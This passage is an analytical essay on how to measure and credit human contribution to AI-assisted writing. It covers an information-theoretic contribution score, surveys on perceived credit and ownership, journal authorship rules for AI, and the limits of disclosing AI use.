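A lawyer has to decide which parts of the letter belong to the writer, but we can also ask how much of the whole letter her prompt accounts for. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, answer this with information theory, which measures the information in an event by how surprising the event is. If a model gives an event probability *p*, the event carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

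A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word) given the text so far. Suppose that at some point in the letter it would give "clinic" a chance of 1 in 1,024 without the prompt and 1 in 4 with it. The word's information falls from 10 bits to 2, so the prompt accounts for 8 of the 10 bits. If the next word is "and", which had a chance of 1 in 2 either way, the prompt accounts for none of its 1 bit. Adding up the bits for every word gives the information in the whole text.

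Xie and colleagues then define the human contribution as

*φ* = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* | *x*)] / *I*(*y*),

where *y* is the output, *x* the prompt, *I*(*y*) the information in the output without the prompt and *I*(*y* | *x*) what remains once the model has the prompt. If the letter carries 300 bits without the prompt and 180 with it, the prompt has removed 120 bits of surprise, and her contribution is 120/300, or 40%.

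To test the measure, the researchers collected 2,000 each of paper abstracts, patent abstracts, news articles and poems. Models then produced new versions from the full text, a summary, the title alone or, except for the poems, the subject alone. As expected, the average score fell as the models received less input. Three people also compared 1,500 pairs of outputs, along with the inputs behind them, and judged which had more human contribution. Their judgments agreed with the measure 95.93% of the time.

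That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because every pair had scores at least 0.1 apart, which made the pairs easier to rank. Most people would see that someone contributes more to a poem by writing a complete draft for polishing than by supplying only the title. The test also checks only the ranking, so it gives no reason to think that a letter with a score of 40% is two-fifths the writer's in any sense she or a teacher would recognise.

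The measure also gives users credit for merely stating the topic. Since *I*(*y*) reflects how improbable the letter is under a model given no instructions, a bare request for "a letter in favour of free buses" earns a share by making "bus" and "fare" more likely. If a teacher set that topic, the student gets credit for information the teacher supplied. The measure by Sharma and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing a document with what a model would write from the task description.

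A high score doesn't mean that the input was good or original. Someone who pastes in a stranger's essay and asks for light polishing will score very well. So will someone who tells the model to include 20 random numbers, which are hard to predict, or to repeat a bizarre falsehood about the bus company. As with the measure by Sharma and colleagues, a sensible argument that the model would have produced anyway adds little to the score.

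Editing after the model has finished can even lower the score. Suppose the letter writer adds a paragraph of her own that carries 100 bits whether or not the prompt is given. If we apply the formula to the final letter, the total rises to 400 bits and the part that the prompt doesn't explain rises to 280. Her contribution falls from 40% to 30%, though she has done more of the work. To avoid this, a user of the formula would have to count the added paragraph separately as human input, which requires a record of who wrote it.

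Xie and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the smallest share a person must have supplied for a model to plausibly produce the text, for cases in which nobody has kept the prompt. If a letter carries 300 bits of surprise, and model-written letters of that kind rarely carry more than 200 once the prompt is known, someone must have supplied at least 100 bits, or a third. A predictable human writer would again get little credit.

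The information measure does help explain why detailed prompts don't persuade the Copyright Office. With 180 bits remaining, the chance that the model would produce this exact letter from the prompt is 1 in 2¹⁸⁰, a number with 55 digits. Even if the prompt accounted for 90% of the information, the remaining 30 bits would leave a chance of about one in a billion. These numbers exaggerate how much the output varies, because many of the alternative letters would differ only by a word or two. But the Office saw the same kind of variation when it ran its prompt twice and got two different cats.

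But a court could not use any value of *φ* to decide who owns the letter, because copyright attaches to particular pieces of expression and *φ* is a percentage for the whole text. A prompt with one very unusual idea can remove a great deal of surprise without supplying any protected expression. A writer whose own paragraph makes up only 5% of a long document owns that paragraph outright.

### Who people think deserves credit

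People assign credit differently from both copyright law and measures based on bits of information. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers about how much credit a partner should get for contributing to a jointly written document. The scenarios varied the kind of contribution, its amount and who had taken the initiative, and all three affected how much credit people gave. People also consistently gave an AI less credit than a human for an equivalent contribution.

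Credit is a reward as well as a record of who supplied what. It can help a colleague get promoted or paid, while a model gains nothing from it. So a person can withhold credit from an AI without being inconsistent, even if they agree entirely about what it contributed. The respondents were also judging scenarios rather than their own work, where they would have had something to lose by sharing the credit. The survey is therefore good evidence of what people consider fair, but not of how accurately they would estimate a model's share. The same people thought it important to disclose the AI's involvement.

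*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced short personal texts with varying amounts of help from a model. Participants generally didn't feel they owned AI-generated text, yet they tended not to name the AI as an author when they published it. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs. Having the model imitate their style didn't change the gap between the ownership they felt and the authorship they declared.

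The gap was larger for human ghostwriters than for AI, which makes it look less like a particular reluctance to admit to using AI. Participants who believed that a human ghostwriter had produced the text were more willing to say that the ghostwriter owned it, but they still put their own names on it. People who sign a ghostwritten text may mean only that they are sending it, as someone does when signing a printed birthday card. The larger study had 96 participants, and little depended on the texts, so we can't assume that a scientist or a novelist would behave the same way.

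Research summarised by Do and colleagues suggests that extensive help from AI can improve a text while making the writer feel less ownership and satisfaction, and that programmers' willingness to disclose AI's involvement depends on how autonomously the system worked. Their editing tool for audio descriptions replaces the single byline with a running record of contributions. If one volunteer refines an AI draft and a second improves that version, the tool lists the contributions of the AI and each volunteer separately. This would prevent the last person to edit the text from getting all the credit, though it wouldn't show who deserves the most.

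### What journals require of an author

Scientific journals care more about who is accountable for a paper than about who wrote each sentence. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says an author must contribute substantially to the research, help draft the paper or review it critically, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. In 2023, the committee added guidance that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

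The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took the same position that year. It adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity. Machine-learning conferences, whose authors build these models, have adopted similar rules. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR told authors that they couldn't list a language model as an author and that they were responsible for everything it wrote for them.

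| | Authorship | What authors must disclose | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | People only | AI use, in the cover letter and in the paper (help with writing in the acknowledgments, help with analysis or figures in the methods) | The human authors |
| COPE | People only | Which tool they used and how, in the methods or a similar section | The human authors |
| ICLR 2026 | People only | Any use of a language model, with its precise role if that was significant | The human authors, with possible rejection for concealing extensive use |

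These rules and copyright law treat the hard case in almost opposite ways. Suppose a researcher designs a study, analyses the results and gives a model a detailed outline, and the model writes every sentence of the paper. If she reviews the text critically, approves it and accepts responsibility, she can meet all four of the ICMJE's conditions. The journal would then consider her the paper's author, while the Copyright Office might find that she owns hardly any of its prose. They differ because she contributed the science, which the journal exists to publish but copyright doesn't protect.

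The second condition now matters a great deal, because this researcher critically reviews the text instead of writing it. It isn't clear that people review AI drafts well. Do and colleagues had 30 novices edit AI drafts of audio descriptions, and found that the draft's wording could anchor their later edits and that they didn't always correct subtle inaccuracies. A scientist checking a paper about her own experiment knows far more than those novices did, but she also knows what the sentences are supposed to say, so she can easily miss a "may" that has become a "does".

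Holding her responsible anyway is sensible, because it gives her a reason to check the paper and gives readers someone to complain to. But this rule only establishes who must answer for the paper. It doesn't describe how the paper was written, since an author can be fully accountable for a conclusion she got from a model.

### What a disclosure tells the reader

In a typical disclosure, the authors state that they used ChatGPT to improve readability and then reviewed the text. This identifies the tool and the task, but not what the authors would have concluded without ChatGPT.

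Knowing that an author used a model may not help readers much in judging whether it changed the author's position. Suppose 60 of every 100 authors use a model, and it changes the position of 6 of them (both figures are invented). Before seeing any disclosure, a reader should put the chance that a given author's position changed at 6%. An honest disclosure of model use raises that chance to 10%. If nearly every author used a model, the disclosure would barely change the estimate.

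Disclosing what the AI was asked to do helps only if the task limits the AI's influence. Correcting spelling usually does, but a request to "improve" a paragraph can turn mild support into strong support, and the writer may describe both tasks as editing. Disclosure rules also can't make people report influence they haven't noticed. The autocomplete users whose opinions shifted even though they accepted no suggestions could truthfully have declared that AI wrote none of their essay.

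The Copyright Office's disclosure rule would also miss a suggestion that the writer read, liked and put in her own words. The Office asks applicants to identify the machine-generated material in the finished work, so that the public record shows what they own. A suggestion she has reworded leaves no such material for her to disclaim.

There is still a reasonable case for requiring authors to disclose more about their use of AI. Journals already make authors name their funders, even though a drug company's grant doesn't prove that the company influenced the results. Knowing the funder helps readers decide what to check more closely. Disclosure of AI use could do the same if it were specific enough. For example, a reader who learns that a model proposed the explanation in the discussion section can ask whether the data support it. Such disclosure would also let researchers compare papers written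 in different ways, which is hard while they have to rely on detectors to guess who used AI.

The comparison with funding has a weakness. Everyone knows which result a drug company would prefer, so readers can infer the direction of a possible bias from its name. They can't do that with "We used ChatGPT" unless they know how that version of the model is biased on that question for that kind of request. The direction of the bias can also differ between a model's own statements and its edits to someone else's.

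The burden of disclosure falls mainly on honest writers. Readers find a writer less credible when they learn that AI helped, so anyone who can hide it has a reason to, and an editor usually can't check. A strict rule could make reviewers suspicious of careful researchers who follow it, while less scrupulous ones avoid suspicion by saying nothing. People writing in a second language would have to disclose AI help more often than others, for help that may not have affected their argument. And if journals require a statement for every minor correction, authors will paste in the same sentence each time and editors will stop reading it.

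On balance, journals would do better to ask for more detail about fewer uses. They could exempt spelling, grammar and similar corrections, then ask whether a model proposed any of the claims, arguments or conclusions, and which. An author can remember such contributions and sometimes document them, so she has a fair chance of answering correctly. Her answer won't reveal every influence, but a reader learns much more from "the model suggested the traffic argument" than from a statement that the author used AI to prepare the letter.

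Where influence matters, authors can keep a record of their thinking from before they used the model. Many scientists already register their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and an editor can compare the plan with the conclusions. An essayist could save her last draft before asking a model to revise it. In the hard case, the writer's 150-word prompt is already such a record, because it shows what she wanted to argue and what she was prepared to concede. If she requested a letter asking the town to consider free buses and the model wrote one demanding them by spring, anyone who has both texts can see the difference. But the prompt can't show whether she got the idea from the same chatbot a week earlier.
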